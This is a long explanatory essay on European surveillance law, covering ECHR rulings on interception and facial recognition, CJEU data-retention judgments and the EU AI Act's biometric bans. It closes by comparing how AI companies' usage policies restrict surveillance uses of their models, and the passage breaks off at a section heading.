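Judging proportionality means weighing how far a measure intrudes against what it is likely to achieve. A British code of practice on interception required officials to weigh the size of the intrusion against the goal, explain why their methods would be the least intrusive, and give evidence of the other methods they had considered. If the detective in the protest example could find the attacker from one shop camera and a witness's description, compiling a list of four thousand marchers and their employers would be disproportionate, however serious the stabbing.

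In cases about secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights considers legality and necessity together. People cannot object to surveillance they do not know about, so the law itself has to protect them. For phone tapping, the court expects the law to specify which offences can justify a tap, which categories of people the police may tap, and for how long. The law must also set out how officials examine and store the recordings, what precautions they take when sharing them, and when they must erase them. Governments have some latitude in protecting national security, called the margin of appreciation, but the court reviews how they use it.

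### Suspicion of a particular person

Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, complained that the law required mobile phone companies to install equipment that let the security service listen to calls directly. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights heard his case anyway, because the law could affect anyone who used a mobile phone and Russia offered no effective way to challenge it.

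The judges found a violation of Article 8 and held that whoever approves interception must be able to verify a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. This means facts that suggest the person has committed or is planning a crime, or another act that can justify surveillance, such as endangering national security. The authorisation must also identify a specific person or a single set of premises. Russian judges often failed to check for reasonable suspicion or to identify a specific target. According to the American Society of International Law, they sometimes approved the interception of every phone call in the area of an alleged crime. Russia's Constitutional Court had recommended that judges check for reasonable suspicion, but lower courts did not always do so.

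This is nearly a pure suspicion test. Applying it to intelligence agencies' cable taps would have ended them, because most people whose emails pass through a cable aren't suspected of anything.

### How the court treats bulk interception

The chance to apply it came in May 2021, when the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that decides the most important cases, ruled on complaints that campaign groups and journalists had brought against Britain after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined an interception regime under a British statute of 2000, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has since replaced. The judges described bulk interception as a process in four stages:

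1. The agency intercepts the traffic on chosen cables and holds it for a time. Some of it is unlikely to be of interest, and the agency may discard that part at once.
2. Software searches what remains. It may use a "strong selector", such as an email address, or a complex query that combines several criteria.
3. An analyst examines the messages that the search has picked out.
4. The agency stores the results, writes reports and shares them, sometimes with foreign agencies.

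The British government argued that it meaningfully interfered with privacy only when it selected a message for examination. The judges disagreed and applied Article 8 to every stage, though they did not consider interception followed by immediate discarding a "particularly significant interference". In their view, both the intrusion and the need for safeguards increase with each stage. *Not So Grand* (2021), from the Information Law and Policy Centre, points out a drawback of this approach: officials' access to stored data no longer counts as a separate and further interference.

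The National Research Council's committee would not call the first stage "collection" if a filter discarded the traffic within hours. The judges' scheme also leads to a different label for Upstream, the part of the American Section 702 programme in which the NSA taps internet cables and keeps the messages that match its selectors. American officials classify Upstream by what the filter keeps, and the British government told the European Court of Human Rights that it was targeted. The court found it "not so very different" from Britain's bulk regime, because both agencies intercepted everything that flowed over certain cables and then filtered it.

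The judges stated that Article 8 does not prohibit bulk interception when a state uses it against serious external threats to national security or other essential interests. They did not require reasonable suspicion, but they did require "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset. That body need not be a court, but it must know the operation's purpose, the cables likely to be involved and at least the categories of selector. Before using a selector that identifies a particular person, the agency must record a justification, and someone inside the agency must check it objectively.

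To decide whether a country complies, the judges ask whether its law clearly defines eight matters:

1. the grounds on which officials may authorise bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which the agency may intercept an individual's communications
3. how the agency obtains authorisation
4. how it selects, examines and uses what it intercepts
5. what precautions it takes when it passes material on
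6. how long it may intercept and store, and when it must destroy the material
7. how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about breaches
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can order

None of the eight criteria limits the number of people whose messages the agency may intercept. The judges then make a "global assessment", in which a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one.

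Britain failed this assessment because of three fundamental defects. A government minister issued the warrants, so nobody independent of the government approved them. The warrant applications did not say which categories of selector the agency would use, so nobody could judge in advance whether those were proportionate. Analysts could also add selectors linked to identifiable people without prior approval inside the agency. They had to justify each new selector by choosing text from a drop-down menu and adding a written explanation, and an independent commissioner could inspect the record later, but the judges wanted someone to check the explanation before the search ran.

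They also criticised the minister's certificate, which limited what analysts could look at, for using descriptions as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". The agency's rules for searching for a journalist's communications also violated Article 10 of the Convention, on freedom of expression, because no judge or other independent body had to approve such a search.

The judges accepted the time limits on warrants, and praised the commissioner and the tribunal that heard complaints. The commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of that year. These strengths did not outweigh the three defects. The 2016 act dealt with the first defect by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve the minister's decision.

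On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) on a country with stronger approval rules, where a special court authorises signals intelligence in advance, including the categories of selector. Sweden still lost, by 15 votes to 2. Its law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and did not require officials to consider individuals' privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. People who complained afterwards had no effective independent review. Prior authorisation by a court is therefore not enough if the later safeguards are weak.

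These protections do not depend on citizenship. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the court allowed an American and an Italian who lived outside Britain to complain about British interception, because any interception and searching of their messages would have taken place in Britain. American rules that protect "U.S. persons" would have covered the American but not the Italian.

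The protection is weaker when an agency gets its data from another agency. By 12 votes to 5, the Grand Chamber found no violation in the rules under which Britain requested intercepted material from the NSA, although no independent body had to approve those requests. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented on this point, gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through a server in the United States. The British agency needs independent approval to intercept the message on its way out, but not to receive a copy that the NSA made at the other end of the cable.

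### Did the judges accept bulk interception too readily?

All 17 judges found that the British bulk regime violated Article 8, but they disagreed about the reasoning. The majority allowed bulk interception itself because terrorists and hostile states use technology that hides them, and because a state cannot use ordinary warrants to monitor people outside its territory. It also reasoned that bulk interception is in principle preventive. Agencies use it to find threats they do not yet know about, so a rule that requires a suspect beforehand does not suit it. The majority also relied on David Anderson's finding that nothing else could replace bulk interception.

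Pinto de Albuquerque called the British government's argument circular. The government had said that bulk interception was incompatible with a suspicion requirement because it was untargeted, but it was untargeted because nobody required suspicion. He counted 23 European states that prohibited untargeted interception, explicitly or implicitly, and only seven that practised it. If Europe had a consensus, he wrote, it was for a ban. He would have let the authorities search only for the communications of people they reasonably suspected, and only with a judge's approval. He warned that a society that treats everyone as a potential suspect is closer to a police state than to a democracy. The court had required individual suspicion in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), a case about counterterrorism surveillance.

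Some of his factual claims go further than his evidence. He argued that agencies mainly use bulk powers on people at home, citing the British government's admission that it might run thousands of searches a week on the metadata of people known to be in Britain. That figure shows heavy domestic use, but he had no comparable figure for searches on people abroad. His complaint that the judges decided with too little information is better founded. They never learned how many selectors the British agency used or how many cables it tapped, and unlike Anderson they had no access to classified material.

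Paul Lemmens, Faris Vehabović and Marko Bošnjak wrote a more moderate joint opinion. They considered even the first stage a significant interference, since people who know that the state probably has their messages may change how they behave. They also objected to the global assessment, because a safeguard isn't a minimum requirement if a government can make up for its absence with something else. In their view, an agency searching for a known individual should have to get a judge's approval and show an objective observer that the person may be involved in activities that threaten a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with someone who is.

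On searches for known individuals, the joint opinion has the better argument. The majority gave up the suspicion requirement because bulk interception starts without a target, but that reason doesn't apply when an analyst searches for someone's email address. The majority's remaining argument is that agencies use very many selectors and must be able to change them quickly. This has some force for metadata, since judges would have to review thousands of searches a week, but less for reading the contents of a named person's messages. The British rules already required the minister's personal approval before an analyst could search the contents for someone known to be in the British Islands, so the agency could evidently work with advance approval.

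### One protester on the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police officers monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days, although the pictures did not give his name. They arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest, and according to Glukhin they told him the station's facial recognition cameras had recognised him. A judge fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, because he had not notified the authorities before demonstrating with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

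In Glukhin v. Russia, the applicant could not prove that the police had used facial recognition to find him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, since the government offered no other explanation for how they had found him so fast. The Court unanimously found violations of Articles 8 and 10. It considered how intrusive the technology was, especially when used on live camera footage; how minor the offence was; and what the data revealed. Information that someone took part in a peaceful protest reveals their political opinions, and so receives heightened protection. The Court concluded that identifying Glukhin met no pressing social need.

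The search for Glukhin hardly counts as mass surveillance under the number test, because the police were looking for one man. The suspicion test does not help him much either, because the police had evidence that he had committed the offence. He won because the offence was too minor to justify facial recognition. A rule against "mass" surveillance would have missed the case, even though the cameras that found him also scanned many other passengers' faces.

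In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether the police may ever use facial recognition. Cristina Cocito (2024) reads the ruling as leaving room for blanket identification of protesters if detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. That reading fits the court's method in *Big Brother Watch*, but a government would still struggle to show a pressing social need to identify peaceful protesters.

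### "General and indiscriminate" retention in EU law

The Court of Justice has dealt mainly with data retention laws, which oblige phone and internet companies to keep metadata, including the locations of phones, in case the authorities want it later. Judges test these laws against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data, and ask whether the interference with these rights is strictly necessary. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more latitude.

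The first important ruling was *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a 2006 directive that required companies to keep all their customers' metadata for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link, even an indirect one, to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. It ruled that EU law does not allow "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but does allow targeted retention to fight serious crime.

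"Targeted" has an unusual meaning here. A government may target categories of people, chosen on objective, non-discriminatory grounds, or it may target places. The judges gave areas with high rates of serious crime, airports and stations as examples. The government need not suspect anyone in those places. An order to keep the metadata of everyone who passes through a large airport could cover tens of millions of travellers a year and still count as targeted. Under the human rights court's *Zakharov* ruling, a judge could not approve the tapping of all their calls.

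According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, national courts worried that these rulings deprived governments of a tool they considered necessary for national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union responded in *La Quadrature du Net and others* (2020), a case brought by French and Belgian groups. The court kept the general prohibition and sorted the exceptions by purpose. The table includes a change the court made in 2024.

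| What the state may require | For national security | For serious crime | For crime in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep everyone's traffic and location data | only during a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | no | no |
| Companies keep the same data for chosen groups or places | yes | yes | no |
| Companies preserve data they already hold ("quick freeze") | yes | yes | no |
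| Companies keep the IP addresses of everyone's internet connections | yes | yes | since 2024, if nobody can use them to build a profile |
| Companies keep the names and contact details of all customers | yes | yes | yes |
| Companies run software over everyone's traffic and location data to find suspects | only during a serious threat, as above | no | no |

Under the first exception, a court or independent body must be able to review the government's order and make a binding decision. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, but the government can renew it while the threat continues. France, which has faced repeated terrorist attacks, could therefore keep an order in force for years. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) called the rulings "a victory and a defeat for privacy".

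The last row of the table concerns a French law under which companies ran algorithms over their customers' metadata to detect possible terrorists. The judges treated this as general and indiscriminate processing of everyone's data, even though officials saw only the results. They required the software's criteria to be specific and reliable, and not based solely on sensitive information such as political opinions. A person also had to re-examine the result before the authorities acted against anyone the software had flagged.

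This approach suits language models better than the human rights court's four stages do. Software searches messages at the second stage, which the judges considered less intrusive than the third, where an analyst first examines them. A model that reads and summarises a million messages does the analyst's work at the second stage. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, it does not matter that no person has read them. The "presumed loyalty" score imagined on Astral Codex Ten would breach the rule about political opinions if a government ordered companies to compute it from metadata. A score based on the contents of messages would be even harder to defend, because the Court of Justice has rejected generalised access to content outright.

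In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that governments may not order general retention of phone data, even to fight serious crime. Graham Dwyer brought the case while serving a life sentence for murder, to challenge the phone data that prosecutors had used against him, as Agence Europe reported in *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. Irish judges still upheld his conviction.

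Two years later the judges relaxed the rules on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. A French authority was pursuing people who shared films and music illegally. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses, and the authority asked internet companies for the names behind them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allowed this for ordinary offences on several conditions:

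- Companies must keep names, IP addresses and other metadata in a "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed profile.
- Officials may use the addresses only to identify suspects, and may not track which websites they visit.
- If someone offends repeatedly, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link the name to the titles of the works that person shared. Software alone may not conduct this review.
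- An independent body must check the whole data system at regular intervals.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the ruling as a partial departure from the strict approach. It is one, because in 2020 the court had allowed the general retention of IP addresses only for serious crime and security. But the conditions reflect the court's consistent concern about whether officials can draw precise conclusions about someone's private life. A list of names and IP addresses does not allow that until someone combines it with other records.

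The human rights court has come closer to the Court of Justice on retention. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it ruled that a law violated the European Convention on Human Rights by requiring messaging services to store everyone's messages for six months and their metadata for a year, and to help the security services decrypt them. EU governments continue to press for wider retention. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (April 2025), the digital-rights network EDRi expected the European Commission to propose new retention legislation in 2026 and considered the ruling on IP addresses important for that debate.

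EU retention rules apply when a government imposes duties on companies. If an intelligence agency taps a cable itself, without requiring a company to do anything, the main European check is the Convention.

### The standard in the International Covenant

Outside Europe, the nearest equivalent to Article 8 is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that the United States has ratified. It protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, family, home or correspondence. UN human rights bodies consider even a lawful measure arbitrary if it is unnecessary or disproportionate. The judges in Glukhin's case quoted a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called on states never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters, but they did not go that far themselves. The UN Human Rights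 Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers that it covers a state's activities that directly affect rights abroad. The American government has long maintained that the treaty binds it only within its own territory. The Committee's views carry authority, but it cannot enforce them.

### What a company could take from this

Neither court's rules apply directly to an AI company's choice. The Convention binds states, and although governments must also protect people from private intrusions, a landlord who compiles a list of marchers is mainly constrained by data protection law. The larger difficulty is that an AI company has much less information than the courts do. The judges in *Big Brother Watch* examined an entire system, from the choice of cables to the handling of complaints, and had years of inspection reports. A company that receives the protest request sees a few lines of text,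 which do not show when the customer will delete the list or whether a marcher could complain to anybody.

A reviewer could still apply some parts of the case law to a single request. Requests often show whether the customer is looking for a named or identifiable person, and whether the result would disclose political opinions, religion or health. The seriousness of the offence also mattered in Glukhin's case, and a reviewer can consider it if the customer states an offence. A classifier could probably learn to separate "identify the man who stabbed someone at the march" from "identify everyone at the march", although a dishonest customer can invent a stabbing. Like the Court of Justice, a reviewer can also ask whether the answer would combine scattered records into a detailed profile, because the company can read the model's output.

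Other parts would have to go into a contract or the product itself. For a police or intelligence customer, a company could require a written reason for every search on an identifiable person and a second official's approval before the model answers. It could also keep the records for an independent inspector. The three defects in the British regime are a useful checklist for such a contract because they concern who approves the operation, what kinds of search it allows, and who checks the searches on individuals. The company would still depend on the customer to appoint officials who take the checks seriously, and a drop-down menu of reasons makes it easy to treat them as a formality.

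Reviewing requests one at a time also fails when a customer splits a mass search into individual ones. If a ministry asks about four thousand marchers in separate requests, each request looks like a search for a single person. The judges would consider them together as one operation. A company can do the same only if it links requests from the same customer and keeps the records long enough to notice the pattern.

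## The surveillance bans in the EU AI Act

European courts usually rule on surveillance after somebody complains, and they examine a whole system at once. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, instead prohibits particular uses of AI in advance, for companies as well as governments. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices and contains no general ban on mass surveillance. In the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the word "surveillance" occurs in Article 5 only in the name of the "market surveillance authorities", the regulators that check products.

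Six of the prohibitions concern surveillance, and a word or two in each determines what it covers. Some AI companies have since copied the wording into their usage policies. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, give examples of what each prohibition does and does not cover. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

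| Practice | Limiting words | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building face databases | "untargeted" | a company's scraper collects every face it finds on social media and makes them searchable | a tool searches the web for pictures of one wanted criminal |
| Predicting crime | "solely" | software rates a man's risk of offending from a profile alone, including his address in a high-crime area | software helps police assess two robbery suspects who took part in dark-web chats about buying guns |
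| Inferring emotions | "workplace and education institutions" | a call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | a call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice |
| Sorting people by biometric data | "biometric", "individually" | software guesses users' politics from their photos, to send them political messages | software sorts people by their clothes or social media activity |
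| Social scoring | "unrelated", "unjustified or disproportionate" | a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no bearing on it, such as a spouse's nationality | a bank scores credit from relevant financial data |
| Live identification by police | "real-time", "publicly accessible" | police compare live camera images with a criminal database to find a shoplifter | police run the software on a concert's footage after the event |

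These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Many of the systems they don't cover are classed as "high-risk", so the Act allows them only if they meet requirements such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

### What the limiting words leave out

The Commission compares "untargeted" scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can without focusing on a particular person or group. Scraping is targeted if someone instructs the tool to collect images of only certain people or a predefined group. A ministry that wanted pictures of everyone at a march could argue that the marchers are such a group. But the Commission also applies the ban to building a database group by group if the result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping, so a ministry that collected pictures this way after every march would eventually violate it.

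The ban on crime prediction is easier to avoid, because police usually have some facts besides a profile. The Commission asks for objective and verifiable facts that link the person directly to criminal activity, and for a meaningful human assessment. Under those conditions, software may flag someone in a crowd whose behaviour suggests they are about to commit a crime. Software may also rate the crime risk of districts, as long as it doesn't use a district's rating to profile a resident.

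The same ban covers only criminal offences. It would not cover software that predicts who will join an unauthorised march where joining is an administrative offence, as Nikolay Glukhin's protest in Moscow was. The Court of Justice could still decide that the offence is criminal in substance, even if national law calls it administrative.

Two of the bans in Article 5 apply only to biometric data, which comes from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, walk or way of typing. This limit matters for language models because the Commission does not count the analysis of written text as biometric. An employer may not use software to judge a clerk's mood from the rhythm of her keystrokes, but Article 5 does not stop him from giving her messages to a language model and asking how she feels. Similarly, Article 5 forbids software that guesses protesters' political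 party from their faces, but it does not stop a language model from sorting them by party based on their posts.

The ban on emotion recognition also does not cover most public places. Cameras used to detect angry faces in a crowd normally fall outside it, even if they incidentally film security guards at work. The ban's exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow, and the Commission does not accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a safety measure.

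The ban on social scoring comes closest to covering the analysis of text. It applies to public and private bodies that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It takes effect only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A government that refused people housing because of the "presumed loyalty" score Astral Codex Ten described would probably break the ban. If it used the score only to decide whose file an analyst read first, it could argue that it had treated nobody badly. Whether or not the ban applies, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts the use of data about political opinions.

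### Live face recognition by the police

The ban on live identification covers only the use of such systems, so companies may still sell them under the high-risk rules. It also applies only to law enforcement, whether by the police or by others on their behalf. The ban therefore covers a shopping centre that scans customers' faces on police instructions, but not one that does so for its own purposes, which must still comply with the GDPR.

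Publicly accessible places include shops, stadiums and concert halls that charge for entry. They do not include prisons, border crossing points, workplaces with controlled entry or anything online. The street that leads to a border crossing normally counts as public, as does the main hall of an airport up to the passport desks. Police body cameras can also fall under the ban. The Commission gives the example of officers filming a demonstration of several hundred people with cameras that can identify faces.

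The Act allows exceptions, but it does not authorise any police force to use them. A force has to get through the following steps:

1. *National law.* The country must have passed a law that allows live identification for at least one of three aims. Governments may allow fewer than three, or none. Without such a law the ban has no exceptions there.
2. *Aim.* Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, and also sabotage and environmental crime.
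3. *Person.* Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They need not know the name. If they learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, they may compare faces there with pictures of the group's members.
4. *Assessment and registration.* The force assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. The public cannot see the part of the database that covers police systems.
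5. *Authorisation.* A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. It has to see objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, the area and the people concerned. The Commission considers a whole city too large an area under normal circumstances.
6. *Urgency.* If the police cannot get approval in time, they may start without it, but they must ask within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.
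7. *Follow-up.* The force notifies two regulators of each use. It may not take a decision that harms somebody legally on the strength of the software's output alone.

Police may install cameras capable of face recognition at a railway station without authorisation under the fifth step, but they need that authorisation each time they want to use the cameras to identify people.

The Commission illustrates these rules with a city festival. Police may not compare everyone at the gates with a list of wanted people in the hope of catching a few, but they may be able to scan the crowd for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and a reason to think he will come.

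The cameras scan every visitor in both cases. Under the number test, the second search is still mass surveillance. The suspicion test, which is closer to what the lawmakers chose, focuses on the man the police are looking for. The result also matters to the visitors. If 200,000 people attend and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will point the police to about 20 innocent people, which is a good reason for the rule against relying on its output alone.

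The Commission explained the requirement of a targeted individual as a way to avoid mass surveillance. Lawmakers also used the phrase in the Act's preamble, where they justified the ban on face scraping partly because the practice creates a "feeling of mass surveillance". The rules themselves use narrower terms.

### Identification after the event

Identification counts as live if it happens without a significant delay. The Act does not define a significant delay, but the Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. Police who scan faces at the door of a concert are identifying people live, but they are not if they run the same software on the recording the next day to investigate a fight. An officer who secretly photographs somebody with a phone and searches a database on the spot may fall under the ban on live identification,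 depending on the circumstances.

Article 26 regulates identification after the event and is considerably looser. Police searching for somebody suspected or convicted of a crime must get approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The detective from the protest example, with a clear picture of the man who stabbed somebody, could therefore search for his name without approval. Article 26 also doesn't limit searches to a list of serious crimes, so police could use one to find a bicycle thief if it was strictly necessary for the investigation.

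The same article contains the Act's closest equivalent to a general ban on mass facial surveillance. Police may never use these systems "in an untargeted way, without any link" to a crime, a prosecution, a real threat of a crime, or the search for a specific missing person. Identifying four thousand people because they attended a march would break this rule. If there was a stabbing at the march, the police could claim a link to an offence, but they would have to explain why finding one attacker required identifying everyone else, since Article 26 limits each use to what is strictly necessary for a specific investigation.

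The wording leaves unclear whether police may search for one person who is not linked to a crime. The Moscow police were looking for a particular man, so their search was targeted, but his offence was only administrative. If the rule forbids only searches that are both untargeted and unconnected to a crime, a European police force could search for a single peaceful protester without breaking it. If either condition is enough, that search would be forbidden. The Commission's guidelines concentrate on Article 5 and do not settle the question.

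None of Article 26 applies yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement covers systems for law enforcement. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. The bans in Article 5 were already in force and remain so, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

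Many police forces will have longer to comply. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems already on the market before the new date are generally exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design is significantly changed. If the systems are meant for public authorities, their suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A force that buys face-search software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore not be bound by the rule against untargeted searches until August 2030.

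The amending regulation also added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers drafted these bans with general-purpose systems in mind. A company breaks them if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the company never intended that use. The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, content classifiers, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. Article 5 has no equivalent clause for surveillance.

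Several of the surveillance bans apply both to anyone who supplies a system "for this specific purpose" and to anyone who uses a system in the forbidden way. A customer can therefore break the law even if the supplier's contract rules out that use. The Commission gives the example of an employer who infers his staff's emotions with a product whose terms of use exclude this.

### A company that scrapes faces and a police force that searches them

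In an example almost identical to one the Commission describes, a company uses an automated tool to collect every photograph containing a face from social media, then converts the faces into a form that software can compare. A customer uploads a picture and learns whether it matches anyone. This business resembles that of Clearview AI, an American company.

The company meets all four conditions of the ban on face scraping. It uses an AI tool, its purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database, the scraping is untargeted, and the pictures come from the internet or security cameras. The ban still applies even though people posted the pictures themselves, because the Commission does not regard a public post as consent to be included in such a database. It also applies even though the tool followed websites' instructions to automated visitors.

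Small changes to the facts would take the company outside Article 5. If it had stopped adding faces before February 2025, only data protection law would apply to its existing database. The same would be true if it collected voices instead of faces, or used the faces only to train software that generates images of imaginary people. The company's location matters less. The Act covers foreign suppliers if they sell their systems in the EU or if somebody there uses the results. A company whose only customers were American police forces could argue that neither condition applied, even if millions of the faces were European.

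Suppose a detective in an EU country uploads a picture of the man with the knife to identify him. The scraping ban does not cover the detective because he scrapes nothing, and the Commission notes that identification falls under separate rules. The ban on live identification does not cover him either if the picture was taken the day before. Article 26 will eventually apply, but it lets him make a first identification without approval.

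The AI Act currently forbids the company to build the database but does little to stop a police force from searching it. The main obstacle to a search is data protection law. The Commission considers that untargeted scraping of faces has no legal basis under that law, and the EU directive on police data allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The force would be in a worse position if it had ordered the scraping itself, because it would be using a prohibited system.

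### National security and defence

Article 2 excludes military, defence and national security uses from the Act. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. The Commission states that such an agency may use live face recognition to gather intelligence outside the Act. An agency that scanned faces at a demonstration for that purpose would not have to follow any of the seven steps.

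The Act exempts AI systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its face recognition system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that offers one system to both police and intelligence agencies must make it comply, but the intelligence agencies may still use it for national security.

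The reach of the bans therefore depends heavily on what counts as national security. The Commission relies on the Court of Justice, which has described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise them, such as terrorism. Road safety does not qualify, and police work to prevent threats to public security counts as law enforcement. The Act still covers the EU's own agencies, including Europol and the border agency Frontex.

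Terrorism is a matter of both law enforcement and national security, since police investigate it as a crime and intelligence agencies treat it as a threat to the state. A government could keep the matching outside the Act by sending the pictures from a tense demonstration to its intelligence service. The Act should apply if the police then used the names to make arrests, but outsiders would have trouble finding out that they had. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to intelligence agencies, so the government would have to show that the operation was lawful and necessary.

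### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. The ban on live identification mainly concerns police forces, but they may face much smaller fines or none, because the Act lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public authorities.

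Regulators have been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision highly fragmented and decentralised, since each country has its own regulators and data protection authorities also have responsibilities. Germany's network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that regulators must assess each case on its own facts, which tends to slow decisions.

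The best-known European penalties for face scraping come from data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, before the AI Act's bans took effect. Clearview replied that it had no customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. It would probably make the same argument against a fine under the AI Act.

### Are the exceptions too wide?

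Digital rights groups wanted a ban without exceptions, and EDRi coordinated a campaign called Reclaim Your Face against biometric mass surveillance. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on automated face recognition in public places. The European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification in June 2023. National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and the final text was a compromise.

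The critics' basic objection is that a search for one person treats everyone who walks past as a possible match. They also argue that the exceptions give cities a reason to install equipment whose use a later government can widen. The list of crimes gives them some support. A prosecutor who regarded a blocked pipeline as sabotage could ask for live face recognition at the next climate march, if national law set a high enough sentence and a judge agreed. Critics also object to the exclusion of national security and to the gaps at borders, where migrants have little power to complain.

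Governments argue that a few uses serve a public interest strong enough to outweigh the risk to people's rights, and the Act's preamble adopts this argument. The Commission gives the examples of a kidnapper driving a child across the country and a man who has killed twelve people at a Christmas market and may have boarded a train. Cameras can watch every station in the next hour, which officers with photographs cannot do. Governments can also point out that any country may refuse the exceptions, and that a judge or independent authority must approve each use.

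The governments have a reasonable case on live identification, at least on paper, because the police must name an aim, a person, a place and a time. But the register is secret, so it is hard for the public to check whether the police keep to those limits. The critics have a stronger case on identification after the event. A list of everyone who attended a march reveals the same opinions whether the police compile it during the march or the next day, and it deters people from joining the next march about as much.

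In an early test of the bans, Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let the police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. The government intended it to cover the Budapest Pride march. Attending a banned assembly was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list. Rights groups argued that the software could work fast enough to break the ban on live identification. A government in Hungary's position can reply that its police only match still pictures later, which Article 5 permits. Article 26 should forbid that too, as an untargeted search with no link to a crime, but not before December 2027. Until then, a court applying the AI Act to such a case would have to ask how long the police waited before running the software.

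## What the published usage policies of AI companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids customers to track a person without that person's consent, whether live or through "analysis of previously collected data". Police who photographed a banned march and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to match the faces would break this rule however long they waited, although Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not stop them from matching the faces the next day.

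OpenAI's revised policy took effect eight days later. Neither company limits its basic rule to mass surveillance or to people in the United States. A jealous husband who feeds his wife's private messages to a model every evening breaks both policies, even though he is watching only one person. The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" appears only where OpenAI writes about governments. Many cases under both policies depend on consent, but each company forbids some uses even if everyone consents.

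### OpenAI's four verbs

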